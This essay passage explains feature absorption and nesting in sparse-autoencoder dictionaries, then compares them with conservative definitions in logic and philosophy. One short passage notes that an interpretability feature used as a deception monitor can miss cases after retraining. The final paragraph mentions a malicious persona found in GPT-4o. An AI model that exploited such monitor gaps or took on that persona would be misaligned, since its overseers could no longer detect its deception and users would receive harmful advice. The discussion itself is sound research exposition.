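Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied items that seem to detect a word's first letter. One item in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate item for "short" also carried the information that the word begins with S. Its vector pointed in the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as strongly as the main item's vector, but the "short" item was about five times as active. Removing its contribution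 greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After the researchers took the "starts with S" direction out of the item, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that training can favour it. They consider two perpendicular features, one of which never appears without the other, as "short" never appears without "starts with S". An autoencoder can use a separate item for each feature, or it can make the vector for "short" the sum of the two features' vectors and turn off the "starts with S" item whenever "short" is present. Both arrangements rebuild the activations perfectly, but training also penalises the total strength of the active items. The table uses the frequencies from one of their simulations, with the words as labels.

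| Input | Share of inputs | Total strength with separate items | Total strength with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Short" | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Other words beginning with S | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption lowers the penalty by a sixth without increasing the error. In the proof, the combined vector can be longer than the original ones, but absorption still lowers the penalty if every vector must have length 1. The combined item then needs a strength of 1.41 on "short", and the average is 0.27.

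In the simulations, the autoencoder recovered all four features perfectly when they appeared independently. Absorption occurred when a narrower feature appeared only alongside a broader one. It also occurred, more weakly, when the narrower feature sometimes appeared alone. The item for the broader feature then had a strength of 1.00 when that feature appeared by itself and 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones.

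A larger dictionary can therefore make an old item less reliable. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 items, one item was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 items, "Lily" had its own item, and the corresponding item for female words was no longer active on it, even though "Lily" is still a female name.

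### How much of a larger dictionary is new?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes, each trained separately on the same layer of GPT-2 small. They counted an item in the larger dictionary as new if its vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller one. When the size doubled from 768 to 1,536 items, 657 of the 1,536 were new. (Bussmann and colleagues give the share as a third, but these figures make it 43%.) The other 879 resembled items in the smaller dictionary, so the larger one used 111 more items to represent roughly the same content.

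Most of this difference comes from the dictionaries' difference in size, because when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of the items had a close counterpart, compared with 57% here. Some of it also comes from training the dictionaries separately. The exact count depends on the threshold, which they set by inspection, at 0.4 for Gemma.

They then added items from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, a method they call stitching. Adding all the new items reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. Adding items that resembled old ones usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

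Suppose the small dictionary has two items, "blue" with the vector (1, 0) and "square" with the vector (0, 1). Their sum, (1, 1), correctly rebuilds the activations for a blue square. The larger dictionary has one item for "blue square", with the vector (1, 1). Its cosine similarity with each old item is 0.71, so it counts as resembling both. If we add it to the small dictionary and keep the old items, the dictionary rebuilds the blue square as (2, 2). To correct this, we have to remove or change the old items, whereas a logician can define "blue square" and keep using "blue" and "square" as before.

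Larger dictionaries contain such combinations. Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 items. This second autoencoder broke down an item for Albert Einstein into simpler ones for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A new item may therefore be shorthand for a combination of old ones, much like a definition. Unlike a definition, however, it reduces the training incentive to keep the old items available separately.

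### Protecting the general items

Bussmann and colleagues protect old items by nesting the dictionaries. In their experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 items have to reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. If the "starts with S" item is in the first group and the "short" item is in a later one, turning off "starts with S" on the word "short" makes the first group's reconstruction worse. With perpendicular features of length 1, the group's squared error on that word rises from 1 to 2.

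With an average of 40 active items per token, nesting reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The nested dictionary explained 70% of the variation in the activations, compared with 72% without nesting, and training took about 50% longer.

Bussmann and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which the errors of larger groups couldn't influence how smaller groups learned. This is closer to adding definitions to a fixed theory. It reduced absorption further when few items were active, but did worse on several other tests, including how well the language model performed with the rebuilt activations. So some influence from larger groups on smaller ones seems useful.

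Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). If someone uses a feature as a monitor, for example to detect deception, the monitor could start missing cases after the dictionary is retrained, even if the language model hasn't changed.

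These results come from a penalty on active items, which language model training doesn't normally include. They show that adding concepts to a learned description can change the existing ones, but they don't show that features inside a language model absorb one another in the same way.

### A good definition can change a limited prover

The contrast with logic needs qualification, because conservativeness concerns what a theory can prove with unlimited time, and a definition can make a proof much shorter. Suppose we add 30 definitions. The first uses an old formula twice, and each later one uses the previously defined word twice. A sentence containing the last defined word may fit on one line, but replacing every defined word with its definition gives $2^{30}$, about a billion, copies of the old formula.

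Other conservative extensions can shorten proofs even more. ACA₀, for example, adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of addition and multiplication. It proves no new sentences about numbers alone, but some theorems of Peano arithmetic have far shorter proofs in it. As the length n of the ACA₀ proof grows, the length of the shortest proof in Peano arithmetic can exceed $2^n$, $2^{2^n}$ and any other fixed tower of exponentials.

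With new definitions, a program that stops searching after a million steps might prove sentences in the old vocabulary that it couldn't prove before. It might also miss some proofs it used to find, because the definitions give it more possible steps to search through. So even a perfect definition can change what a limited prover does. Language models also do a bounded amount of calculation for each token, so requiring an updated model to give exactly the same answers is stricter than requiring conservativeness.

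### Should a new concept add nothing?

Philosophers also disagree about whether non-conservativeness is a fault. In *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), Michael Dummett discusses "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. People who used the word applied it to anyone German and took it to imply that the person was cruel. The word therefore let them infer "he is cruel" from "he is German", although neither sentence contains it and nothing else in the language supports the inference. Dummett argued that the grounds for applying a word should be in harmony with the consequences of applying it, and he took this kind of new inference as a sign that they were not.

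Robert Brandom, in *Articulating Reasons* (2000), agrees that the word is objectionable, but because the inference is bad, not because it is new. He accepts that logical words must be conservative, which would rule out tonk. For other words, he argues, new inferences show that a concept has content of its own. One of his examples is temperature, which supported more inferences as scientists found new ways to measure it and learned more about its effects. The concept lets someone infer from the height of mercury in a tube that a pond will freeze, though both can be described without mentioning temperature.

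Philosophers of mathematics have a similar dispute about Hume's Principle, which states that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if we can pair them off one to one. Some philosophers regard it as a definition of "the number of", but it isn't conservative, since adding it to second-order logic lets us prove that there are at least n objects, for any n. George Boolos found another principle of the same kind that is consistent by itself but contradicts Hume's Principle. Anyone who accepts non-conservative additions therefore has to check them against one another, whereas conservative definitions never conflict in this way.

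The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of non-conservative definitions need a way to tell acceptable additions from unacceptable ones, because a definition can't make Mercury larger than Venus. Developers have a similar problem with learned concepts. The malicious character that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o resembles Dummett's example, because it links bad car advice to bank robbery. But if a model learns that two drugs are dangerous together, its answer to an old question about headaches should change for a patient who already takes one of them. A penalty for departing from the base model's answers to old questions would discourage both the harmful change and the useful one.
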